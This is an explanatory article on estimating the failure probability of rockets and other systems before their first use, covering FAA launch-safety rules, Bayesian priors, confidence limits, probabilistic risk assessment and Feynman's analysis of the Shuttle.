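# Estimating the Chance of Success of Engineered Systems That Have Never Operated

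## Putting a probability on something that has never run

Engineers, regulators and insurers often have to state how likely a machine is to fail before anyone has used it. They would usually estimate this by dividing failures by attempts, but a machine that has never run has no attempts. Rockets are a well-documented case, because a new design usually makes its first flight at full power and cannot be brought back if something breaks, and somebody has to approve that flight beforehand. Researchers now ask the same question about advanced AI systems that nobody has used yet.

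A rocket that breaks up in flight drops debris along its path, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches in the United States, requires an analysis of the risk to the people underneath. Its handbook expresses that risk as expected casualties, the average number of casualties per launch if the same launch were repeated thousands of times. A value of 0.00003 corresponds to thirty casualties in a million launches. The calculation multiplies the probability that the vehicle fails by the harm a failure would do, so a failure probability ten times too low understates the risk from failures by a factor of ten. A probability that is too high can keep a sound vehicle on the ground. For crewed vehicles, NASA sets numerical requirements for loss of crew (the death or permanent disablement of the crew) and loss of mission (failure to complete the mission), and someone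 has to estimate both before the first launch.

### What the probability of a single flight means

Probability has two common interpretations. The frequency interpretation treats it as the share of many repeated trials that produce a given outcome, such as the half or so of coin tosses that land heads. The degree-of-belief interpretation treats it as how strongly someone expects an outcome, given what they know.

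A maiden flight happens only once, so estimating its chance of success as a frequency requires grouping it with other flights, and the estimate depends on the group. Yoo and Kim (2020), in *A Study on the Estimation of Launch Success Probability*, sorted the world's orbital rockets into 240 families and found that 173 first flights succeeded, a failure rate of 28 per cent. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, looked only at American vehicles from experienced developers. They took the first two flights of each new model since 1980 and found 15 failures in 151 attempts, or 10 per cent. A new rocket from an established American company belongs to both groups, and these calculations don't determine which failure rate is right for it. The FAA finds it more useful to treat launch probability as a degree of belief, because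 conditions vary too much for anyone to repeat a launch identically many times.

Whichever interpretation they prefer, analysts nearly always model flights as Bernoulli trials, which end in success or failure, have the same chance of failure every time, and don't affect one another. This conveniently reduces a flight history to a count of successes and a count of failures, but analysts must first decide which flights count as failures. The FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, a draft circular released for comment in August 2025, defines failure in terms of public safety. A rocket that delivers its satellite but drops debris outside the planned area has failed, whereas a flight need not count as a failure if its satellite reaches the planned orbit and then never switches on, even though the mission failed.

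Real launches break the model's assumptions. Engineers change a vehicle between flights, especially after a failure, and in Yoo and Kim's count the success rate rises from 72 per cent on first flights to 94 per cent from the sixth flight onward. In practice, an analyst needs the flights only to be exchangeable, which is a weaker condition than being identical. Cases are exchangeable if swapping them would change none of the probabilities, given what the analyst knows. Suppose someone learns that a rocket failed twice in ten flights but not which two. The flights are exchangeable for that person if every pair seems equally likely to be the two that failed, but not if the early flights seem more likely to have failed.

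Treating a system's trials as exchangeable is a judgement about the analyst's information. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that anyone who treats an indefinitely long series of successes and failures as exchangeable must reason as if every trial had the same unknown failure rate, with a probability distribution over its possible values. That distribution, before the system's own results come in, is the prior. Where exchangeability holds only in part, analysts can adjust for the differences. The FAA's draft circular, for example, lets an operator give flights of an earlier version a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how much the vehicle has changed since. At a weight of one half, an earlier success counts as half a success.

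### Laplace's rule and the beta distribution

Dividing failures by flights gives no useful estimate for new systems, where one is needed most. If a system has never flown, the fraction is undefined. If it has flown a few times without failing, the fraction is zero, which the FAA points out would imply that flying over major cities carries no risk until the first failure. But a rocket with a true failure probability of one in ten has a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of completing its first five flights without a failure.

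Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way round this in the eighteenth century, while asking how sure one can be that the sun will rise tomorrow. Write q for the failure rate, and assume that before any trials every value of q between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For a given q, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − q)^n. Averaging over all values of q turns this into 1/(n + 1). By the same sum, the chance of n + 1 successes in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing 1/(n + 2) by 1/(n + 1) gives the probability that the next trial succeeds, once n trials have all done so:

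(n + 1)/(n + 2)

Under the rule of succession, if k of n trials have failed, the probability that the next one fails is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

Benedict (1968), in *Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items*, reached the same formula by a more physical argument. He worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory on single-shot explosive devices, which had no history and are destroyed by testing. If the quality of 1,100 production lots is spread evenly from all bad to all good, and ten items from each are tested, about 100 lots will pass all ten tests. Most of the poor lots will fail, so the average share of good items in the lots that pass is 11/12.

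The beta distribution extends Laplace's rule to other starting assumptions. Beta(a, b) is a distribution over q whose height at each value is proportional to q^(a − 1) × (1 − q)^(b − 1), and its mean is a/(a + b). Laplace's even spread is Beta(1, 1). A record of k failures and n − k successes has a probability proportional to q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k). Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by this probability, the exponents add, and the result is another beta distribution, Beta(a + k, b + n − k). Updating therefore needs no more than addition: failures go on to a, successes go on to b, and the new estimate of the failure rate is

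(a + k)/(a + b + n)

In effect, a and b are the numbers of failures and successes the analyst assumes before the first flight. A large a + b means the analyst holds a firm opinion that would take many flights to change.

With a Beta(1, 1) prior, a rocket that has never flown has an estimated failure probability of 1/2. One successful flight changes the distribution to Beta(1, 2), with a mean of 1/3. Ten successes in ten flights change it to Beta(1, 11), with a mean of 1/12, or about 8 per cent.

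The estimate of 1/2 is doubtful because it comes entirely from the prior, and it is well above the 28 per cent success rate that Yoo and Kim found for first flights worldwide. It also depends on whether the analyst applies the rule to the whole rocket or to its parts. If each of three stages is given a 1/2 chance of success and the stages fail independently, the rocket's chance falls to one in eight, although the analyst has learned nothing new about it. The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) accepts Laplace's prior, "one hypothetical failure in two hypothetical flights", only for a vehicle that has already flown twice. For a newer vehicle, it uses the record of similar vehicles.

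### How much the prior matters

The Jeffreys prior, named after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys, is a well-known alternative to the even spread, or uniform prior. It is Beta(0.5, 0.5), which amounts to half a failure in one attempt. Its shape follows from a rule that gives the same answer whether the analyst writes the unknown as a failure rate, as odds or on some other scale. It puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does, so a single result moves it further.

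| Record | Failures ÷ flights | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flights | undefined | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One success | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| One failure | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Ten successes in ten | 0 | 0.083 | 0.045 |
| One failure in ten | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 19 failures in 67 | 0.284 | 0.290 | 0.287 |

The last row is a real count from the FAA's draft circular, which pools the first two flights of new vehicles by new operators. With that much data, the choice between the two priors hardly matters. More data reduces the effect of the prior when the record includes a fair number of failures, but less so when the record is clean. After ten clean flights, the uniform estimate is nearly twice the Jeffreys estimate, and the ratio stays close to two as clean flights accumulate. After a thousand, the uniform prior gives a failure probability of 1 in 1,002 and the Jeffreys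 prior 1 in 2,002, so the vehicle would meet a requirement of 1 in 1,500 only under the Jeffreys prior.

Yoo and Kim tested six priors on their 240 families by updating each prior with a family's flight record and comparing the result with the family's raw success rate. The typical error was 9.2 percentage points for a weak prior fitted to the same families, 10.1 for the Jeffreys prior, 14.7 for the uniform prior and 22.5 for a prior worth about eight flights. This ranking is almost inevitable, because each estimate already includes the flights used to check it. A prior that adds few imaginary flights will stay close to the raw rate whether or not it would have forecast the next launch well. The test is therefore better evidence of how far a strong prior pulls an estimate than of which prior to use before a first flight.

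### Confidence limits and Bayesian intervals

A single probability does not show how little evidence may support it, so analysts usually add a range. Two kinds of range look alike but mean different things.

A confidence limit comes from a procedure whose limits would cover the true failure rate in a stated share of repeated samples. For a vehicle with ten clean flights, the FAA's 2005 guide gives an upper limit of 0.15 at 80 per cent confidence. At a failure rate of 0.15, ten clean flights would happen only about 20 per cent of the time, and less often at any higher rate. The calculation uses no prior and gives no probability that this particular vehicle's failure rate is below 0.15. Suppose a hundred rocket designs all have a true failure rate of 0.2. About eleven of them will have no failures in their first ten flights, and each of those will get an upper limit of 0.15, which is too low.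 The procedure still has at least 80 per cent coverage, because the other designs get higher limits, which cover 0.2.

A Bayesian interval does give the probability that the failure rate lies within it, but it requires a prior. After the same ten flights without a failure, a uniform prior gives an 80 per cent probability that the failure rate is below 0.136. With the Jeffreys prior, the bound is 0.077.

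Confidence limits are easily mistaken for Bayesian intervals. A note in the FAA's guide states that there is a 40 per cent chance that the true failure probability lies outside the 60 per cent confidence limits, which only a Bayesian interval can support. Benedict's report shows why this mistake often matters little. After n trials without a failure, the confidence that reliability is at least R is 1 − R^n, the formula behind demonstration tests, while a uniform prior gives a probability of 1 − R^(n + 1), as if one extra trial had succeeded. The misreading is therefore nearly harmless if all failure rates seemed equally likely before the trials, but it can mislead badly when other evidence, such as the developer's earlier failures, already made a high rate more plausible.

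A range can also describe the average system rather than the one being assessed. From 15 failures in 151 flights, Cross and Vesely calculated 5th and 95th percentile bounds of 1 in 16 and 1 in 7 on the probability of failure, and warned that these apply to the average across vehicles. The bounds don't account for differences in quality control between programmes, so an individual rocket's probability of failure could be well outside them.

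### Ignorance and chance

These estimates involve two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation, which remains even when the rates are known exactly. The FAA's handbook illustrates it with four simulated break-ups of the Space Shuttle, all with the same failure time and the same probabilities for where the pieces go. The debris lands in a different pattern each time, with different odds of casualties. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the rates themselves, and more flights reduce it.

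Under the uniform prior, an unflown rocket has a 1/2 chance of failing its first flight, the same as a fair coin's chance of landing tails. The rocket's chance of failing its first two flights is 1/3, which is higher than the coin's 1/4 chance of landing tails twice, because a first failure is evidence that the design is bad.

Benedict's figures show that a good test can still leave the failure rate very uncertain. After eight clean trials, the uniform prior gives a mean failure rate of 10 per cent, but there is still a 25 per cent chance that the true rate is between 10 and 20 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that it is between 20 and 30. The mean is enough to calculate the chance that the next flight succeeds, but using it alone leads to errors when a decision covers several flights. For the rocket with ten clean flights, treating the mean of 1/12 as the known failure rate gives a 42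 per cent chance of ten more. The full distribution gives 11/21, or 52 per cent, because a vehicle that has flown ten times without trouble may well have a failure rate much lower than the mean.

### Five views

The choice of prior usually matters little once a vehicle has a long record. Before the first flight there is only the prior, and people disagree about where it should come from and whether anyone should supply one. Many launch regulators start from the record of similar vehicles that other developers built and flew in comparable circumstances. Practitioners of probabilistic risk assessment calculate the probability from the failure probabilities of components and the accident sequences that link them. Reliability growth modellers assume that failure is most likely on the first flight and becomes less likely as engineers find and remove defects. Advocates of demonstration testing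 make no claim until a set number of trials has succeeded. Sceptics hold that no one can produce a figure good enough to act on until the system has operated.

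## Starting from the record of similar vehicles

The main argument for starting from the record of similar vehicles is that it includes causes of failure that nobody thought to analyse. Rockets fail when parts break, but also when an engineer misjudges a load or when two components that worked on the ground interfere with each other in flight. An analyst who adds up the risks of the parts can include only the failures already identified, while a count of past flights also includes failures that nobody foresaw.

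Past launches support this argument. Cross and Vesely report that new vehicles failed significantly more often on their early flights than probabilistic risk assessments predicted. They explain that these assessments usually describe a mature vehicle, after testing and flight experience have removed many of the defects. In its draft circular, the FAA similarly warns that real vehicles typically miss their reliability targets by a wide margin until they are very mature. Under the draft, operators may use a parts-based estimate only if it agrees with the flight record.

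The argument works only if the earlier rockets are a fair guide to the new one. Over 25 years, the FAA has changed how it chooses those rockets and how much weight it gives their record.

### From fixed figures to similar vehicles

In October 2000 the FAA proposed assigning every new rocket a failure probability of 0.31 for each of its first 15 flights and 0.10 for each of the next 15. After 30 flights, an operator would calculate the probability by dividing the rocket's failures by its flights. Under this proposal, a rocket that had succeeded on all of its first 14 flights would still have been assigned 0.31 for its fifteenth, while one that had failed on eight of its first 15 would have been assigned 0.10 for its sixteenth.

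The FAA and the US Air Force, which ran the main launch ranges, worked out a replacement together. The FAA published it as a guide in November 2005, and described the earlier proposal there as rigid. For a rocket with fewer than two flights, the guide tells analysts to use the record of all vehicles "developed and launched in similar circumstances". It lists five factors that may decide which vehicles those are:

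- the design of the vehicle
- how the developer built and integrated it, including how much testing of the whole system took place
- the experience of the team
- the results of similar vehicles from the same operator
- the country where the developer built and launched it

There were too few launches to sort by all five. The agencies' joint working group found that whether the developer had built a successful rocket before mattered a great deal on the first two flights. Between 1980 and 2002, developers without a past success had 8 failures in 11 attempts, while experienced developers had 5 in 18. The bar for "experienced" was low. A developer needed at least one rocket with a demonstrated failure probability of 33 per cent or less, which on the guide's own scale took only two flights without a failure, or one failure in four flights.

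Twenty-nine flights is a small sample, but the gap persisted as more flights came in. *Bayesian Reliability Estimation of a New Expendable Launch Vehicle* (Hong and Kim, 2014) lists 13 failures in 16 flights for inexperienced developers and 7 in 24 for experienced ones, up to 2008. If experience made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. Slides from the FAA's *Flight Safety Analysis (FSA) Workshop #2* (2024) still cite the developer's experience in explaining why the first two flights are treated separately.

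### Calculating the baseline

The 2005 guide's baseline estimate for a rocket's first two flights is the upper limit of the two-sided 60 per cent confidence interval on the failure rate, rather than the raw rates of 73 and 28 per cent. The interval leaves 20 per cent at each end.

For experienced developers, the upper limit is the failure rate q at which five or fewer failures in 18 flights would happen only 20 per cent of the time. The binomial distribution gives the chance of each possible number of failures, so the analyst adds up the chances of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 failures and looks for the q that makes the total 0.20:

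Σ (i = 0 to 5) C(18, i) × q^i × (1 − q)^(18 − i) = 0.20

Here C(18, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 18 flights failed. At q = 0.30 the sum is 0.53, so a record this good would not be unusual. At q = 0.40 the sum is 0.21, and it reaches 0.20 at a slightly higher q. The lower limit is the failure rate at which five or more failures would happen 20 per cent of the time. The same calculation for 8 failures in 11 flights gives the figures for new developers.

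| Developer | Record, 1980 to 2002 | Raw failure rate | Lower limit | Upper limit (baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 8 failures in 11 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Experienced | 5 failures in 18 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

The argument for using the upper limit is that underestimating the chance of failure puts the public at risk, while overestimating it burdens only the operator. The extra caution also shrinks as evidence grows. With 50 failures in 180 flights, the raw rate would still be 0.28, but the upper limit would fall from 0.40 to about 0.31.

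Using the cautious figure of 0.40 instead of 0.28 raises an experienced developer's calculated risk by about 45 per cent. The margin covers only the uncertainty in the old rockets' average, so the guide relies on judgement to allow for differences between those rockets and the new one. The FAA may adjust the baseline estimate for the operator's experience and other factors, and may accept expert opinion case by case.

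### After the second flight

From the third flight onward, the guide drops the similar vehicles and uses only the rocket's own record. Its table lists reference values, each the midpoint between the 60 per cent limits. In its worked case, a rocket has failed twice in eight launches, and the limits are 0.10 and 0.46. The reference value for the ninth launch is therefore 0.28, between the raw failure rate of 0.25 and the 0.30 that Laplace's rule gives. If all eight launches had succeeded, the limits would be zero and 0.18, and the reference value 0.09.

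Analysts can adjust the reference value within the limits, so their estimate for the rocket with two failures could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.46. A failure that exposed poor quality control might raise the estimate, and a proven fix might lower it. The guide also mentions the Space Shuttle's booster seals, which leaked more often at some temperatures than at others before the Challenger accident. In such a case, the same vehicle might reasonably get different estimates in different weather.

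The estimated probabilities of failure change abruptly when the method changes after two flights. A new developer's estimate is 0.86 for the first flight and stays there for the second, even if the first succeeds, unless the FAA adjusts it. After two successes it falls to 0.28. An experienced developer's estimate starts at 0.40 and also falls to 0.28 after two successes, so experience, which the method treated as very important for the first two flights, no longer affects the estimate for the third.

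The FAA and the Air Force commissioned two outside reviews of a draft of the guide, one by the consultancy Futron with Ali Mosleh, a reliability researcher at the University of Maryland, and one by Valen Johnson, a statistician at the University of Michigan. Both reviews found the approach technically valid given the practical constraints, and counted its simplicity and cautious bias as strengths. Futron and Mosleh added that parts of the method did not meet the standards of classical statistics, which does not, for example, treat the upper end of a confidence interval as the best estimate of the rate. They also said that no method could fully meet those standards because there was too little directly relevant data.

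### Carrying the old record forward

Bayesian methods avoid the jump by treating the earlier vehicles' record as a prior, which the new rocket's own flights gradually outweigh. The 2005 guide cites the Bayesian method in Seth Guikema and Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's *Bayesian Analysis of Launch Vehicle Success Rates* (Journal of Spacecraft and Rockets, 2004) as an example of an acceptable approach.

According to Hong and Kim, Guikema and Paté-Cornell started with a uniform prior for each existing type of rocket and updated it with that type's launches. They then averaged the resulting beta distributions, one per type, and used the result as the prior for a new rocket. This meant assuming that a new rocket would perform about as well as the average existing one until it had flights of its own.

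Averaging the earlier rockets' distributions gives a different estimate from pooling all their flights into one record. Suppose there are only two earlier rockets, one that failed once in 18 flights and one that failed five times in eight. With uniform priors, their estimated failure rates are 0.10 and 0.60, so the averaged prior gives the new rocket a failure rate of 0.35. If its first flight succeeds, the estimate falls to 0.23, because a success is much more likely from a rocket like the reliable one. If the first flight fails, the estimate rises to 0.57. Pooling the same 26 flights gives a starting estimate of 0.25, which a success lowers only to 0.24. Pooling treats the two rockets as if they shared one failure rate, whereas averaging preserves the difference between them, so the new rocket's early flights can show which one it resembles.

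Hong and Kim object that Guikema and Paté-Cornell used the rockets' whole flight histories, including years of routine launches after the early defects were gone. Worldwide records of that kind give a reliability of about 0.9. Hong and Kim thought this far too optimistic for South Korea, which was then developing its own rocket after two failures and then a success with one it built jointly with Russia. They collected the first two flights of the first rocket from each of 13 countries or groups of countries, and 15 of those 26 flights had failed. They applied the FAA's upper limit to that record and got a failure probability of 0.67 for the first launch.

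This is a better match for a newcomer's first flight, though it relies on a very mixed group, from Sputnik's launcher in 1957 to South Korea's in 2009. With Bayesian methods, a poor choice of earlier rockets does less damage as the new rocket's own results accumulate, but the methods don't solve the problem of choosing which rockets to use.

### How much weight the old record gets

The more weight the analyst gives the old flights, the more slowly those results change the estimate. For example, using experienced developers' record of 5 failures in 18 flights directly as a prior gives Beta(5, 13), with a mean failure probability of 5/18, or 0.28. If the new rocket's first flight succeeds, the estimate becomes 5/19, or 0.26.

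At one-fifth weight, the same record counts as 1 failure in 3.6 flights. The prior is Beta(1, 2.6), and its mean is still 0.28 because failures and successes shrink by the same factor. After one success, the estimate is 1/4.6, or 0.22. Hong and Kim reduced the weight further, so that the whole prior counts as a single flight. The table applies that weight to the same record.

| Weight of the old record | Before the first flight | After one success | After one failure | After ten successes |
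|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full (18 flights) | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| One-fifth (3.6 flights) | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| One flight in total | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.03 |

Scaling the whole record up or down therefore does not change the estimate for the maiden flight. From the second flight onward, it determines how much each result changes the estimate. An analyst who gives the record full weight in effect treats the new rocket as exchangeable with the old ones, and ten successes in a row still leave the estimated chance of failure at 0.18. If the record is scaled down to the weight of one flight, a single failure more than doubles the estimate.

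Hong and Kim chose a weight of one flight because they didn't want their 26 old launches to overwhelm the new rocket's results. Their estimated failure probability starts at 0.67, falls to 0.34 after one success, and rises to 0.84 after one failure. That weight may be too low, since a single success is fairly weak evidence about a rocket from a developer with no experience. Their argument doesn't justify one flight over, say, three or four. The weight should depend on how much earlier rockets differed from one another. If they all had similar failure rates, their record is a good guide and should get a high weight. Hierarchical models estimate this variation from the data, and Johnson developed one as part of his review for the FAA.

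Choosing a different weight for each flight does change the starting estimate, because it may reduce the counts of successes and failures by different proportions. Working stage by stage also changes it. Seven of Hong and Kim's 13 rockets had three stages, and half of those rockets' 14 flights succeeded. The first stage failed in 2 of the 14 flights, the second in 1 of the 12 that got that far, and the third in 4 of the remaining 11. Taking the FAA's upper limit for each stage and multiplying the three chances of success gives 0.26 for the first launch. Taking the upper limit once, for 7 failures in 14 flights of the whole rocket, gives about 0.36. The stage-by-stage calculation gives a lower estimate from the same data because it adds a safety margin three times.

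### The current rule and the draft circular

The FAA didn't base its current rule on either formula. It broadly rewrote its launch-safety regulations in *Licensing and Safety Requirements for Launch* (2006), then replaced much of the older framework with Part 450, issued as a final rule in December 2020 (FAA, 2020). The old and new regulations were both in effect for five years. In March 2026, the FAA announced that all launch licensing now takes place under Part 450 (FAA, 2026).

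14 CFR 450.131 applies to vehicles returning to Earth as well as to launches. If a vehicle or one of its stages has fewer than two flights, the estimate must account for all previous flights of vehicles developed and launched, or re-entered, in similar circumstances. From two flights onward, it must account for the vehicle's own record "in a statistically valid manner". The section doesn't set a number or a formula, so operators propose a method and the FAA decides whether to accept it.

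The FAA's draft circular of August 2025 describes one acceptable way to choose the similar flights:

1. Set criteria for similarity and use them to collect an initial set of flights.
2. Divide those flights into phases that match the new vehicle's, such as a stage burn or a stage separation.
3. Decide how to score the outcome of each phase.
4. Check whether the criteria really separate flights with different failure rates.
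5. Settle the final set, giving less weight to flights that are less similar or about which little is known.

The criteria cover the vehicle, the developer's approach to reliability, and the organisation. The FAA wants operators to consider factors missing from a parts list, such as audit practices, safety culture and staff turnover. It also separates developers who try to remove weaknesses before launch from those who "fail fast, fail forward", because the second group generally has more failures on early flights. Outsiders can rarely inspect another company's processes, so the draft suggests indirect signs. For example, a customer who puts a valuable satellite on a rocket has probably demanded more checks than one who flies a dummy payload.

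The scoring works by stage or phase, which the FAA prefers to treating the rocket as a single unit. A phase that never starts gets no score. In the draft's example, four of nine rockets fail during the first stage and two of the other five during the second. The second stage therefore has a 40 per cent chance of failing if it starts. At launch, the chance that the rocket will fail during the second stage is 22 per cent, because it has a 56 per cent chance of getting that far. Analysts can also use different sets of similar flights for different phases. For a winged vehicle returning from orbit, they might use the record of capsules for the phase with the heaviest loads, but not for the glide to the runway.

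An operator can check the criteria by computing a beta distribution for each group of flights, starting from the Jeffreys prior, and seeing how far the distributions overlap. Heavy overlap means the data don't support treating the groups separately. In the FAA's example, this test supports separating one group of new operators from the rest but fails to separate two others.

Unlike the 2005 guide, the draft has operators keep the similar flights in the calculation after the second flight and combine them with the vehicle's own record, usually by a Bayesian update. Operators may drop the similar flights only when the vehicle has a significant history that demonstrably differs from that of the similar vehicles. The FAA no longer prefers the older regulations' table of binomial limits, nicknamed the "Christmas tree", because it ignores prior information about the vehicle or operator.

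The draft advises that the predicted failure probability should not normally be lower than the vehicle's own failure frequency. This fits awkwardly with the Bayesian update. If a rocket fails on its only flight, that frequency is 1, and any Bayesian estimate will be lower. The word "normally" presumably allows for this case. Without that exception, the advice would cancel the effect of the prior when the prior is most useful.

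### When to re-examine the method

The draft also includes a test for whether a method has become too optimistic. After a failure, the operator counts the flights from the previous failure to this one, so failures on flights 10 and 40 give a gap of 30. The operator should consider re-examining the method if

gap < 1/(1.5 × P)

where P is the failure probability that the method predicted for the flight that has just failed. If P is 8 per cent, the right-hand side is 8.3, so a gap of 30 is no cause for concern. A gap of seven would be.

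The factor of 1.5 is meant to allow for uncertainty, but it allows for little. If the true failure rate is exactly 8 per cent, as predicted, and flights are independent, the gap between two failures will be eight flights or fewer 49 per cent of the time, so the test would trigger a review after about half of all failures. If the true rate is twice the prediction, it would trigger a review after 75 per cent of failures. This modest difference fits the FAA's description of the test as a "checkpoint" rather than proof of a fault.

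For new rockets, the test has the opposite problem. The gap between two failures is at least one flight, so the condition can never hold if the predicted probability of failure is two-thirds or higher. The 2005 baseline of 0.86 for new developers could not trigger a review however often the rocket failed. At the experienced developers' baseline of 0.40, only two failures in a row would trigger one. This leaves the choice of similar vehicles largely unchecked during the first few flights, when the estimate depends on it most. The test also detects only predictions that are too low, which suits an agency that protects the public but doesn't help an operator whose estimate is too high.

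The circular still appears to be a draft. The FAA invited comments until 24 September 2025 and planned to post the final version on its website, according to the accompanying notice, *Advisory Circular No. 450.131-1, Probability of Failure* (2025). In April 2026 the agency's list of issued circulars, *Commercial Space Advisory Circulars (ACs)*, still went straight from 450.117-1 to 450.137-1. Even the final circular would be guidance, so operators could still propose other methods.

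The paperwork for the rule may change before the rule itself does. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline Space Licensing*, the FAA proposed in October 2026 that applicants document three items once for their whole flight safety analysis, instead of for every part of it, including the failure probability. AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* reports that the agency plans a broader overhaul of its licensing framework in 2027.

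## Adding up the risks of the parts

Some new systems have no close predecessors. No earlier vehicle resembled the Space Shuttle, a winged spacecraft that rode to orbit on the side of its fuel tank, and engineers cannot tell from a count of satellite launches how likely a lunar lander is to strand its crew. For such systems, they use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which estimates the risk of the whole system from the risks of its parts. A NASA slide presentation, *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Shuttle Decision Making Process*, lists the three basic questions of PRA: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be.

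PRA has advantages even when similar vehicles exist. The FAA's 2005 guide starts every rocket from an experienced developer at the same baseline, whether it carries one guidance computer or three. PRA accounts for that difference, and it can use ground tests of engines and valves, which a count of past flights leaves out. Unlike a failure rate taken from other rockets, it also divides the total risk among causes, so engineers can see which repair would reduce the risk most. For example, Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, cites a NASA model in which a fatal software error during ascent had a probability of 1 in 600 on the first Shuttle flight and ranked seventh among the risks to the crew.

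### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a loss of steering, and follows events forward in time. It branches wherever the outcome could go either way, until every path ends with the crew either safe or dead. A fault tree starts with one failure and works backward to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Analysts join the smaller failures with two kinds of gate. At an AND gate, all of them have to happen to cause the failure above, so their probabilities multiply if the failures are independent. At an OR gate, any one of them is enough, so their probabilities roughly add if they are small.

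A hypothetical capsule has three identical flight computers, any one of which can steer it. Each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. They sit under an AND gate, so the chance of losing all three is 0.01³, or one in a million. The steering machinery has no spare and fails once in 2,000 flights. An OR gate joins the computer and machinery failures, giving about 501 losses of control per million flights. In the event tree that follows, the escape system has to detect the problem, which it does 95 per cent of the time, and then its motor has to fire, which also has a 95 per cent chance.

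Now suppose that one computer failure in ten comes from a fault in the software that all three run. The chance of losing all three becomes 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000.

| Outcome per million flights | Computers fail independently | One failure in ten affects all three |
|---|---|---|
| Control kept | 999,499 | 998,499 |
| Control lost, crew escapes | 452 | 1,354 |
| Control lost, motor fails to fire | 24 | 71 |
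| Control lost, escape system doesn't detect it | 25 | 75 |
| Total loss of crew | 49 | 146 |

The shared fault triples the risk to the crew. The computers, which contributed almost nothing before, now account for two-thirds of that risk. Adding more identical computers would not help, because they would run the same software.

Orr describes a training session in September 1981 in which all four of the Shuttle's primary flight computers froze while astronauts practised an emergency landing in a simulator. One engine had shut down about a second after another, which restarted a routine that had not finished running. All four computers ran the same code, so all four failed. A backup system took over after ten seconds. The error had been present on the first Shuttle flight that April. An analyst who treated the four computers as independent would have assigned almost no probability to all four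 failing together.

### The Shuttle before Challenger

NASA rarely used such methods in the Shuttle's early years. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes the agency's resistance to them and quotes its former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything". Challenger broke up 73 seconds into the programme's 25th flight in January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

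The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management the very low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

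Feynman compared these claims with the available records. The range safety officer, responsible for protecting the public during launches, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a more reasonable rate for mature rockets. Special care over parts and inspection might bring it below 1 in 100, he wrote, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle used two solid boosters, which doubled the risk of a booster failure per flight. NASA officials answered that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

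Feynman found four estimates of the chance that the three main engines would fail. NASA management gave 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, gave 1 in 10,000, and engineers at NASA's Marshall centre gave 1 in 300. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Feynman made his own rough estimate from the engines' record of perhaps 16 serious failures in about 250,000 seconds of running time. Thirteen of those failures came in the first half of that time, so engineers had apparently fixed many of the defects. He guessed that there would be at least one more unexpected serious failure in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so this works out at 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known problems that engineers had not yet solved.

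Feynman's criticism of the booster seals, whose failure destroyed Challenger, also applies to estimating risk by counting successful flights, because earlier launches with damaged seals count as successes. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals on those launches, in one case to a depth of a third of the seal's radius. Because test seals had failed only when cut a full radius deep, officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning that the design was not working as expected.

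Management defended its 1 in 100,000 figure as engineering judgement, which shows the danger of doing without a risk assessment. The Shuttle programme lost two vehicles, Challenger and Columbia, in 135 flights. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been about one in a million if management had been right, and 39 per cent if the risk per flight had been the engineers' 1 in 100.

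### What a good model would have missed

Safie and Fuller, of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, write that the agency has used quantitative risk methods extensively since the Challenger accident. Its Shuttle model eventually became detailed enough to apply to past flights. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, adjusted the model to match the design at key flights, starting with the first, and calculated the risk of losing the crew and vehicle with thirty years of hindsight. The estimated risk was 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 for the 133rd. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, reproduces a newspaper account of the same work that gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16.

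Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights. It then fell in steps, mainly after engineers learned from the two accidents what to fix. It also rose at least once, when NASA changed how it applied insulating foam to the fuel tank to comply with a federal directive. More debris then struck the vehicle, and the estimated risk went up by about 80 per cent.

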